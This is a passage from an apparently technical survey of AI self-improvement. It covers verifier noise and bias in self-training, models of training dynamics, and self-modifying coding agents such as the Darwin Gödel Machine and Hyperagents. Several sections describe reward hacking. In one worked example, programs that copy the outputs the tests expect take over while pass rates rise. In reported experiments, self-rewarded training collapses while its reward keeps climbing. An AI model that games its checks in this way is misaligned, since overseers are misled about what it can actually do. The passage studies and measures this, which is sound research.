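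With a limit of 35 checks, switching from the first procedure to the second would raise the success rate from 1.6 per cent to 100 per cent, even though both can solve the same tasks if they run for long enough. If the rules allow changes to only four of the operators, 81 of the 2,187 targets are reachable, so no improvement in search can raise the success rate above 3.7 per cent. Lu's procedures were simple programs, not language models, but an agent's score can likewise rise as it gets better at finding the solutions available to it, then flatten once it has found them all.

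Forecasting a continued rise therefore requires evidence about what the agent can still learn. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* summarises a position paper by Schaul, who argues that an agent in a closed system can master any capability if its feedback is informative and aimed at the right target, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. The survey also reports Zenil's more pessimistic result that language models training on their own output can't improve without limit unless they also build symbolic models or keep receiving information from outside. An agent could have a positive κ today whether or not it meets these conditions.

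Even when κ is rising, showing that the agent is getting better at improving itself requires a swap test of the old and new improvers. The speed of progress isn't a reliable sign either. In Burtsev's model of AI research, more computing power or human effort can produce rapid progress without self-amplification, and a system that has just become self-amplifying can appear to make ordinary progress.

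## When a training step raises capability: generation, verification and noise

The slope between two checkpoints shows whether an agent's score rose or fell, but not why. In *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, Chojecki models a single training step and derives a condition under which it raises the score on average. Whether training keeps raising the score depends largely on how the agent's attempts are verified, and on whether the verification errors are random or systematic.

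### The generator–verifier–updater loop

Chojecki divides the step into three parts. The generator draws tasks from the battery and attempts them. The verifier gives each attempt a score, V, which sets how much the attempt counts in training. The updater adjusts the model's weights so that attempts that count more become more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the old model.

An attempt's weight in training is proportional to e^V, where V is its score, or to e raised to some multiple of V. If the weight is e^V and there are two attempts, one scoring 1 and the other 0, the first gets 73 per cent of the training signal and the second gets 27 per cent.

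V is different from the capability score C. C comes from the outside exam, while V comes from whatever the agent can consult as it trains. Chojecki fits many existing methods into this scheme:

| Method | Generator | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (board games) | Plays games against itself | The rules of the game |
| STaR (reasoning) | Writes worked solutions | An answer key |
| Self-debugging coding agent | Proposes patches | A compiler and a set of tests |
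| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Answers prompts | A model that predicts people's preferences |
| Self-Instruct (synthetic data) | Writes instructions and answers | The same model with a different prompt |

He also proves that the scheme can express any smooth update rule. The proof starts with the update and works backwards to scores that would have produced it. Those scores needn't match anything the agent computes, and the theorem covers harmful updates as well as useful ones, so its generality isn't evidence that self-training works.

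### Scores that don't discriminate

If the verifier gives every attempt the same score, the expected update is zero. Suppose a model answers a question with "7" 60 per cent of the time and "8" 40 per cent of the time. Training on a "7" pushes the model towards 7 with a strength of 0.4, the probability it doesn't already give to 7. Training on an "8" pushes it the other way with a strength of 0.6. The average push is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

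Chojecki concludes that the expected κ is zero too. This is only approximately true, because individual updates still move the weights at random, which lowers the average score wherever the score curves downwards.

Even an accurate verifier can be uninformative. In *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks*, Chojecki points out that a proof checker always gives the same verdict on the same proof, which removes one source of noise. But if the checker rejects all eight of an agent's attempts at a theorem, the agent learns nothing from them. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, only about one in 1,250 batches of eight contains a success, so the agent needs a better generator.

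### The Variance Inequality

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's weights, as one long list of numbers |
| C(θ) | The capability score of a model with those weights |
| g | The gradient of C, which points in the direction of fastest increase; its length, ‖g‖, is the slope in that direction |
| u | The update that training produces |
| η | The step size; the new weights are θ + ηu |
| ρ | Alignment, the amount of g in the average update |
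| ξ_G | Generator noise, from chance in which tasks and attempts the agent samples |
| ξ_V | Verifier noise, from random errors in scoring |
| σ_G², σ_V² | The average squared lengths of ξ_G and ξ_V |
| b | Bias, a systematic error in the update |
| L | An upper limit on how sharply C curves |

Chojecki writes the update as

u = ρg + ξ_G + ξ_V + b

and assumes that b is negligible. Both kinds of noise average zero and are uncorrelated with each other. Because C can't curve more sharply than L allows,

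C(θ + ηu) ≥ C(θ) + η(g · u) − (L/2)η²‖u‖²

where g · u measures how far the update goes in the direction of g. Its average is ρ‖g‖², since the noise cancels out. The noise doesn't cancel in ‖u‖², whose average is ρ²‖g‖² + σ_G² + σ_V². Therefore

expected gain ≥ ηρ‖g‖² − (η²L/2)(ρ²‖g‖² + σ_G² + σ_V²)

The first term is the gain from the aligned part of the update. The second is a curvature penalty, which grows with noise because noise lengthens the step without making it more useful.

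The Variance Inequality is the condition that the right-hand side is positive. With signal-to-noise ratios SNR_G = ‖g‖²/σ_G² and SNR_V = ‖g‖²/σ_V², it becomes

ρ > (ηL/2)(ρ² + 1/SNR_G + 1/SNR_V)

Suppose ρ is 0.5, both ratios are 0.1, and ‖g‖ and L are both 1. The guaranteed gain is then 0.5η − 10.125η²:

| Step size, η | Guaranteed expected gain |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0040 |
| 0.025 | 0.0062 |
| 0.05 | −0.0003 |
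| 0.1 | −0.051 |

The score can still rise when this number is negative. L describes the worst possible curvature, so the inequality is sufficient for improvement but not necessary.

### The hallucination barrier is a speed limit

Chojecki argues that an agent that checks its answers only by asking itself whether they are correct has about as much verifier noise as generator noise. He says such an agent will rarely satisfy the inequality at realistic step sizes, so its score will stagnate or drift downwards. He calls this the "hallucination barrier" and uses it to explain why naive self-correction fails.

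But the gain shrinks in proportion to η and the penalty in proportion to η², so a small enough step always has a positive expected gain if ρ is positive and the bias is negligible. Any step below

η_max = 2ρ / [L(ρ² + 1/SNR_G + 1/SNR_V)]

will do, as Chojecki proves in another corollary of the same paper. For an agent that judges itself he assumes a ρ of about 1. With both ratios at 0.1, its steps have to be shorter than 0.095/L. If both ratios were a hundred times worse, the limit would be about 0.001/L. Noise makes this agent slow, but it doesn't stop it.

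Assuming a ρ of 1 and no bias also leaves out the likeliest reason for self-correction to fail, which is that a model tends to approve its own mistakes. With bias included, the expected gain from a very small step is

η(ρ‖g‖² + g · b)

Noise limits how fast an agent improves, but bias can prevent it from improving at all. If ρ is 0.5 and the bias is −0.6g, the average update is −0.1g, so small steps lower the expected score. Removing all the noise would only make the decline steadier.

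Chojecki's shorter version of the result, in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, has the same gap. It replaces L with the actual curvature in the directions of the noise, which is more precise, but it assumes perfect alignment and noise that averages to zero. Under those assumptions, small steps always help, so its extra condition on the amount of noise is unnecessary.

### The best step, and the advice to strengthen the verifier

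The guaranteed gain is a quadratic in η. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best step:

η* = ρ / [L(ρ² + 1/SNR_G + 1/SNR_V)]

This is half of η_max. Substituting it back gives the best guaranteed gain:

ρ²‖g‖² / [2L(ρ² + 1/SNR_G + 1/SNR_V)]

Chojecki's "central message for practitioners" is to "strengthen the verifier, not the generator". The formula doesn't favour either, because the two noise terms enter it in the same way. For the agent above:

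| Change | Best guaranteed gain | Compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0062 | 1 |
| No verifier noise | 0.0122 | 2.0 times |
| No generator noise | 0.0122 | 2.0 times |
| ρ rises from 0.5 to 1, with the same noise | 0.0238 | 3.9 times |
| No noise at all | 0.5 | 81 times |

Even a perfect verifier can leave the gain only about doubled, because the generator noise remains. The advice to improve the verifier is right when most of the noise comes from it. If the verifier's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR_V) were 0.01 and the generator's (SNR_G) were 1, removing the verifier noise would multiply the gain by 81, while removing the generator noise would add 1 per cent. Chojecki acknowledges the symmetry between generator and verifier, but argues that the verifier is usually easier to improve in practice.

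Averaging several judges can reduce verifier noise. If their errors are independent, ten judges cut the squared noise by a factor of ten, which makes the gain 1.8 times as large in this example. By Chojecki's formula, the largest safe step can't double here however many judges are added, although he states that it grows in proportion to their number. Averaging judges that make the same mistakes doesn't reduce bias.

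The agent can also make more attempts before each update, which reduces both kinds of noise but uses more resources. Ten times as many attempts give 9 times the gain, 80 times as many give about 40 times, and 1,000 times as many give 75 times. κ, the gain per unit of resource, therefore falls only slightly at first and then much further. Because more attempts don't remove bias, bias is a better reason than noise to work on the verifier.

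### Accepting wrong answers more often than right ones

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, get a similar result for verifiers that only accept or reject. They summarise such a verifier by

J = (share of right answers it accepts) − (share of wrong answers it accepts)

A perfect verifier has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. They study GRPO, a popular training method that samples a group of answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the standard deviation. If p is the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly and s is the standard deviation of the verdicts, then in the simplest case

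dp/dt = −ηJp²(1 − p)²/s

Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting the verdicts. Accuracy on separate problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

They estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with perfect verdicts. Their equation implies that this delay grows as the model improves. If the verifier misjudges a quarter of right answers and a quarter of wrong ones, reducing the share of wrong answers from 50 to 10 per cent takes 2.4 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and reducing it from 10 to 1 per cent takes 4.9 times as long. Most of the extra delay near the end comes from rejecting right answers. If the verifier's only errors were accepting wrong answers, going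 from 10 to 1 per cent would take about 1.4 times as long.

Even with perfect verdicts, the rate of progress varies with how often the model is right. It is fastest when the model gets half its answers right, and 4.6 times slower when it gets only a tenth right. A model that starts at 10 per cent on a problem will therefore improve at an increasing rate until it reaches 50 per cent and then slow down, even though its training method never changes. If a model never produces a right answer, its share of wrong answers, p, stays at 1.

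### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, used the generation–verification gap to measure how much a model could improve by learning from its own judgement of its answers. The gap is the average quality of the answers after the model has filtered or reweighted them, minus the average quality before. They show that the gap is positive if, on every problem, the weights correlate positively with the true quality of the answers.

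For a verifier that accepts or rejects answers to one problem, the gap is

c(1 − c)J/A

where c is the share of right answers and A is the share that the verifier accepts. Suppose a model is right 40 per cent of the time and accepts 80 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. It accepts half of its answers, 64 per cent of the accepted answers are right, and the gap is 24 points. The gap always has the same sign as J.

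If the model trains until it reproduces its accepted answers, it reaches 64 per cent. Further gains depend on the kind of error, even though the first-round error rates are identical. If the verdicts are random, so that the model may reject an answer it accepted before, the same filter works again and the model reaches 83 and then 93 per cent. If the model always gives the same verdict on the same answer, it now accepts everything it produces, so the gap is zero and it stays at 64 per cent.

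Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem from seven families of models that had not been trained to follow instructions. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models had almost no positive generation-verification gaps. When larger models reasoned in writing before scoring an answer, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew with pre-training compute. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes at which a gap appeared are weak evidence about current models.

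The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41 per cent correctly but had a gap of less than one point, presumably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check it either. On four-by-four sudoku, the same model solved only 8.8 per cent of the puzzles but had a gap of 17 points. Checking a full grid is much easier in principle than filling one in, but smaller models had practically no gap on sudoku, which suggests that they couldn't carry out the check.

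When one model judged another's answers, larger judges widened the gap, while larger generators narrowed it because their mistakes were harder to spot. This gives Chojecki's advice some support. But a strong generator usually starts from a higher score, so a small gap isn't a disadvantage in itself.

Repeating the process didn't help for long. With Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero in two or three rounds, at about the same pace for every size. The two smaller models gained more in the first round than their gap allowed, because training had also taught them to put answers in the format the exam required. If we estimated κ from exam scores alone, we would mistake this formatting gain for better mathematics.

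Training also made the models' answers less varied. The models became more likely to get at least one right answer in a few attempts, but less likely to do so in a large number of attempts. Rad and colleagues' equations predict a loss of variety even among right answers, because the solution method that is most common at the start eventually displaces the others.

### The shape of the training curve

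Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned the idea of a gap into equations for a whole training run. They measure "uncertainty", which is low when a model gives its answers a high probability. U_s is the uncertainty of a typical answer, and U_v is the uncertainty of the best of 16 answers, as chosen by the model itself. With G = U_s − U_v for the gap and t for the number of passes through the training problems, they assume that

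dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here k and b describe how strongly the gap drives learning, and α and β describe how fast the solver and the verifier respond. The solver learns faster (α is greater than β), so the gap closes and the learning slows down. The gap approaches b/k, and U_s approaches

U_s(0) − [α/(α − β)] · [G(0) − b/k]

along an exponential curve with decay rate k(α − β). Each pass closes the same fraction of the distance that remains. For a model with one billion parameters and no special training in mathematics, the fitted decay rate was 0.244, or about 22 per cent of the remaining distance per pass.

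Sun and colleagues trained four small models for ten passes and found that exponential curves explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in uncertainty. They report these accuracies for two of the models on the training problems, whose answers the models didn't see:

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | MATH (competition problems) | 30.3% | 45.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | GSM8K (school problems) | 73.4% | 88.5% |
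| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 36.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% |

The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because an exponential with a free starting point, end point and speed will fit almost any curve that flattens smoothly. The fit also describes the models' confidence rather than their accuracy. Accuracy rose as uncertainty fell in most cases, but when Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini trained on MATH by marking their own answers true or false, both accuracy and uncertainty fell after several passes. The models were becoming more confident in wrong answers, so a forecast based on uncertainty would have missed a negative κ.

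The formula for the end point also has odd implications. If α is 2, β is 1 and b is 0, U_s ends at 2U_v(0) − U_s(0), so with the same verifier, a solver that starts out worse ends up better. If U_v starts at 0.5 and U_s at 1.1, the solver's final uncertainty is −0.1, which is impossible because no answer can have a probability above 1. The equations may describe a curve well over ten passes and still predict its end point poorly.

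Sun and colleagues also tried to raise the limit by adding answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. On MATH, this added 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama. On GSM8K, where DeepSeek-V3 scores 91 per cent and the small models had already reached about 89, Phi-4-mini gained 0.1 points and Llama lost 0.8. The added answers raised the limit where DeepSeek-V3 was far better than the small models. Adding them early rather than late changed the results by at most 2.2 points.

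### When more training lowers the score

Training can start with a good verifier and still end badly, because training changes which mistakes the agent makes. In Rad and colleagues' simplest model, all wrong answers have the same chance of acceptance. Suppose instead that a set of software tests accepts 90 per cent of correct programs, 10 per cent of ordinary wrong ones, and every program that uses a trick, such as copying the outputs the tests expect. At first, 50 per cent of the agent's programs are correct, 49.5 per cent are wrong in ordinary ways and 0.5 per cent use the trick. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind by e raised to its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to total 100 per cent.

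| Round | Correct programs | Programs accepted by the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 89% |
| 10 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 93% | 91% |
| 40 | 65% | 94% |
| 60 | 20% | 98% |

J starts at 0.79, which looks safe. By round 10, almost all the remaining wrong programs use the trick, and J has fallen to −0.09. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so an agent that monitored only its test results would not detect the problem.

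*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in real training. The researchers rewarded Qwen3-1.7B-Base, another small model, for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to mathematics problems. On three sets of competition problems, the model at first matched or beat a copy trained on the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The researchers also varied four training settings across five kinds of self-generated reward, and performance eventually declined under nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

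How training failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the total probability of an answer produced very short answers, since every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. With majority voting as the reward, performance declined more slowly.

He et al. explain the early gains as "sharpening", in which each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, whether or not it is right. If five updates each double the odds, a majority answer with a 60 per cent share rises to 98 per cent. If that answer is wrong and the right answer started with a 30 per cent share, the right answer falls to 1.5 per cent. When they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

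Sharpening explains why accuracy levels off better than it explains why accuracy collapses. If the majority answers never changed, the model's accuracy would settle at the accuracy of its original majority votes, which is usually higher than that of a single answer. Accuracy can end up far below that level only if training turns some correct majorities into wrong ones. Training on some problems can also change the model's answers to others. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems where the reward mostly went to wrong answers, and it learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. The rate of capability gain can therefore be negative on the training problems and positive on the exam, or the reverse.

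They expect rewards from outside checks, such as compilers and proof checkers, to work for longer, and report preliminary evidence for this. A compiler doesn't get less reliable as the model improves. But a fixed set of tests covers only some cases, and a model that programs better may also be better at finding the cases they miss.

In Chojecki's model of an agent that exploits its own scoring system, the alignment ρ falls by a constant γ for every unit of distance that the weights travel. An agent that starts at ρ₀ can therefore travel at most ρ₀/γ before its training signal becomes useless. Smaller steps don't extend that distance, and noisy updates use up some of it without raising capability. To detect the problem, he suggests counting the outputs that the verifier ranks near the top and the outside exam ranks near the bottom, which he calls "AI slop". If these are the verifier's top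 fifth and the exam's bottom fifth, a verifier with no information would put 4 per cent of outputs in this category by chance, so a higher share means that the verifier is misleading the agent.

Training on unfiltered synthetic data can also do damage, even with no false signal to exploit. Song and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models got worse after training on model-generated data, and one in which a reliable verifier helped prevent this. To see how the damage can occur, suppose a model answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and in each round it retrains to match the frequencies in 100 of its own answers. Its expected accuracy stays at 60 per cent, as the result on uninformative verifiers implies. But chance moves its actual accuracy up or down each round, and once it reaches 0 or 100 per cent it stays there. Rad and colleagues compare this kind of sampling error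 to genetic drift. On average, the chance that two of the model's answers differ falls by 1 per cent per round, so it halves in about 69 rounds.

After enough rounds, the model gets 60 per cent of such questions right every time and never gets the others right. Its average score would stay the same on an exam that allows one attempt per question, but would fall from 99.99 per cent to 60 per cent on an exam that allows ten.

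## Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent's scaffold is a program, so an agent that can edit software can also edit its own scaffold. Several research groups have run agents on this task and published scores, costs and controls, so κ can be calculated for real agents. The systems in this section all leave the model's weights unchanged.

### Propose, test and keep

The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Such proofs are out of reach for practical agents. A new testing tool might help one language model and confuse another, and nobody can prove in advance which will happen. Current systems run an experiment instead, in a loop:

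1. Pick an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. Give a language model the records of that agent's failed attempts and ask for a change that would help in general.
3. Have the agent make the change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. Run the child on benchmark problems.
5. Store the child with its score, and start again.

The Self-Taught Optimizer (Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) was an early version. It used a language model to improve programs, scored the improver by the quality of the programs it produced, and used that score to update the improver. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, point out that it worked only on algorithmic puzzles, such as finding values that make a logical formula true, and not on general software work. Other systems don't improve in separate rounds. Ren and colleagues describe Gödel Agent, which changes its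 own code while running, and Live-SWE-agent, which builds itself new tools during a task.

### A rate from real checkpoints

Robeyns and colleagues' system, SICA, ran mostly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, the version with the highest utility so far edited SICA's code. Benchmark scores made up half of the utility measure, and low cost and speed made up a quarter each. The first version could change a file only by overwriting all of it, but SICA soon wrote tools for editing parts of files. Fifteen rounds cost about $7,000 in model fees.

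One of SICA's benchmarks was 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects that human reviewers have confirmed are solvable. SICA's score rose from 0.17 to a best of 0.53 in round 14, an average gain of 0.024 per round, or 0.051 per $1,000. The equivalent compound growth rate is 7.9 per cent per round, or 18 per cent per $1,000.

Improvement slowed over the rounds, but the averages don't show this. The table below uses the best score so far and divides the $7,000 evenly among the rounds, which is reasonable because the average cost of attempting a problem showed no clear trend.

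| Rounds | Best score | Gain per round | Gain per $1,000 | Growth per round | Growth per $1,000 | Total log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.17 to 0.38 | 0.042 | 0.090 | 17% | 41% | 1.10 |
| 5 to 10 | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.018 | 0.039 | 4.3% | 9.5% | 0.37 |
| 10 to 15 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.012 | 0.026 | 2.4% | 5.3% | 0.24 |

The curve flattens on every scale, including log-odds. SICA still failed almost half the problems, so its score could have kept rising.

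The best score so far tends to flatten even when the agent's underlying ability isn't changing, because a record gets harder to beat. Averaging the scores in successive groups of four versions avoids this problem. The averages are 0.175, 0.345, 0.410 and 0.438, so the gains still shrink, from 0.170 to 0.065 to 0.028. The last gain is 0.14 smaller than the first. If each version attempted each of 50 problems once, that difference would have a standard error of about 0.065. The slowdown is therefore probably real, but the data come from a single run.

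The rate also depends heavily on which benchmarks are used. SICA's other three benchmarks covered file editing, finding definitions in code, and competitive programming, and scores on them rose by only 0.05 to 0.09 between the first version and the last. The unweighted average of all four benchmarks rose from 0.498 to 0.633, or 0.019 per $1,000. That is two-fifths of the rate on SWE-bench Verified alone between the same two versions.

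SICA hardly improved in a second experiment, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Its main agent often just passed the question to a sub-agent built on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. On its own, o3-mini scored 87 and 79 per cent on the two tests, while the first version of the whole system averaged 76 per cent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the scaffold's additions interrupted the model's reasoning.

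### Keeping weaker versions

Always building on the best version can lead to a dead end. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept every version that could still edit code and gave each of them a chance to be the next parent. The chance is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

An agent that scores 0.5 and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that scores 0.4 and has none gets 0.27, so the weaker but less explored agent is nearly three times as likely to be picked. The line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench Verified included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

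The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) ran for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. OpenAI's o1 read the failure records and proposed changes, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet then made. The agents used o3-mini to solve the second benchmark, Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran three versions of the DGM, each with one component changed.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot subset |
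|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

One version of the system has the starting agent make every edit, which tests whether agents that are better at coding are also better at improving agents. The full system scored 11 points higher than this version on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that they are. It also produced a larger share of child agents that could still edit code, 51 per cent compared with 32.5 per cent.

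But both systems ran for the same number of rounds, not on the same budget. A full DGM run on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version with a fixed improver cost about $10,000. The full system gained about 1.4 points per $1,000, and the fixed-improver version gained about 1.9. The fixed-improver version's gains tapered off early, so spending another $12,000 on it might not have raised its score to the full system's, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

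Part of the gain came from extra search. The DGM modified itself in several ways, one of which was to attempt a problem several times and have a model pick the best answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run. Some of the gain was also specific to the problems used for selection. The score rose by 24 points on the Polyglot subset that guided the search, but by 16.5 points on the full benchmark, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The model that proposed changes could see the hidden tests, although Zhang and colleagues found no sign of memorised answers when they inspected the changes.

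The evolved scaffold sometimes helped other models greatly. It raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 19.0 per cent with the original scaffold to 59.5 per cent. But on Polyglot, moving the evolved scaffold from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet added just over one percentage point, or about three problems out of 225. Zhang and colleagues count this as generalisation too, though a gain that small could easily be chance.

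### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that good problem-solvers have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found only a weak link between the two. They define an agent's clade as the agent plus all its descendants, and its clade-metaproductivity as the expected score of the best agent in the clade when the search ends. The scores that the DGM and SICA use to choose parents correlated with long-term success at only 0.27 to 0.44.

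The Huxley–Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates clade-metaproductivity by pooling every test result in the clade:

successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 problems and its descendants solved 12 of 40, while agent B solved 4 of 10 and its descendants solved 26 of 40. A has the better score, but the success rate of its clade (the agent and its descendants) is 0.36, compared with 0.60 for B's, so HGM would usually edit B next. This estimate correlated with long-term success at 0.63 and 0.78 on the two benchmarks. HGM also tests agents one problem at a time, so it can abandon a weak child agent after a few failures.

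On 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified, HGM's best agent solved 34 (56.7 per cent), while the best agents from its two rivals solved 32 (53.3 per cent) and 30 (50 per cent). One rival, SICA, broke down after using 45 per cent of its budget. The other, the DGM, used 2.38 times as many processor-hours as HGM, a saving that is more impressive than HGM's two-problem lead.

Clade-metaproductivity is a good guide for finding a strong final agent, but it doesn't isolate skill at self-improvement. For example, an agent that scores 0.60 and produces only copies of itself has a clade success rate of 0.60. This is higher than the rate for an agent that scores 0.20 and whose children all score 0.50, even though only the second agent improved anything.

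Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of clade-metaproductivity would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that searching for proofs uses none of the budget and that each edit uses one unit of it. The result covers which edits to accept but not how much they improve the agent.

### More evidence for each edit

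The DGM and HGM base each edit on one failed attempt. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's method of choosing parents and adds two kinds of edit. The first is based on comparing the same agent's attempts at two problems, which can reveal a recurring mistake. The second is based on comparing two agents' attempts at the same problem, so that one agent can copy a habit from the other.

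Liu and colleagues ran their system (MGM) and HGM from the same starting agents, with 200 tests and 24 edits each. Both systems used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model. They then took the scaffolds evolved on Polyglot and tested them on two other benchmarks, with no further edits.

| Benchmark | Start | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified subset | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
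| SWE-bench Pro (harder projects) | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

On the SWE-bench Verified subset, MGM solved only three more of the 60 problems than HGM. Its lead on Polyglot is much larger, but Liu and colleagues could do few repeat runs. When they removed the comparison between agents, MGM scored 74.6 per cent on Polyglot, less than HGM, even though it still had one kind of edit that HGM lacks. Luck may therefore account for several points in these scores.

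The experiment shows that a better improver can get more from the same budget. But people designed the better improver, so it doesn't show an agent improving its own ability to improve.

MGM's results add a third system for which SWE-bench Verified gains can be set against resources:

| System | Resources | Score | Points per round or edit | Points per unit of resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 15 rounds, $7,000 | 17% to 53% | 2.4 | 5.1 per $1,000 |
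| DGM | 80 rounds, $22,000 | 20% to 50% | 0.38 | 1.4 per $1,000 |
| MGM | 24 edits, 769 GPU-hours | 68.3% to 78.3% | 0.42 | 1.3 per 100 GPU-hours |

The systems used different models and subsets of problems, so the table is not a ranking. A single system's rate also varies by benchmark. MGM gained 13 points per 100 GPU-hours on Polyglot, ten times its rate on SWE-bench Verified.

Liu and colleagues' simulation suggests why such curves can bend either way. They model a scaffold as L components, d of them faulty, and a problem as needing k components to work. The chance of solving a problem is then

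((L − d)/L)^k

Suppose L is 20 and k is 4. Fixing one component when ten are faulty raises the score from 0.063 to 0.092, while fixing the last faulty one raises it from 0.81 to 1. The last fix adds about six times as much because most problems need several components to work together.

As the agent improves, it also has fewer failures to learn from, and each failure involves fewer faulty components. Suppose a test and an edit each take one unit of effort, and no edit breaks anything. The agent tests until it fails, then picks one of that problem's components at random to repair. Its expected gain per unit is 0.0075 with ten faulty components, 0.0138 with five and 0.0078 with one. The same improver therefore speeds up and then slows down, whereas SICA's curve shows only a slowdown.

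### Swapping the improvers

In the DGM, a fixed, handwritten procedure decides what the agent should try to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) removes this restriction. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. Letting the meta agent edit itself matters most outside programming, where getting better at the task doesn't make an agent better at editing code.

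They ran each method five times for 100 rounds on two tasks at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions, the scoring formulas used in training a simulated robot. These are the median scores on problems kept out of the search:

| | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
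| Starting meta agent makes every edit | 0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| DGM with procedures handwritten for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The starting score of 0 on paper review is misleading because the agent's answers were in the wrong format. Zhang and colleagues note that some of the gain came from learning the format. The relative rate of gain is undefined because the starting score is zero. The lead over the handwritten DGM was not statistically significant.

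Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k, to measure how well a meta agent improves task agents. The meta agent gets a starting task agent and k rounds in which to produce better ones, and it cannot change itself. Separate validation problems are used to choose the best task agent it produces, and imp@k is that agent's test score minus the starting agent's. Two meta agents can therefore be compared by swapping one for the other while keeping the starting agent and k the same.

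Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards, and transferred one or both of their parts to a new task. The task was to grade solutions to mathematics olympiad problems, with experts' grades as the standard.

| Transferred part | imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
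| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Skill at improving agents can transfer to a new domain. Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent, which had written itself a tool for tracking scores across versions and a memory of what had worked. Agents from the handwritten DGM had an imp@50 of 0 on the same task. This transfer is much better evidence of skill at improving than a positive κ.

The advantage may be mostly a head start. The starting agent again scored 0 because of its answer format, so an improver that fixed the format quickly would get a large imp@50. When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and new ones reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant. Starting from a strong human-designed grader, a transferred meta agent raised accuracy on the full benchmark only from 0.561 to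 0.601. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

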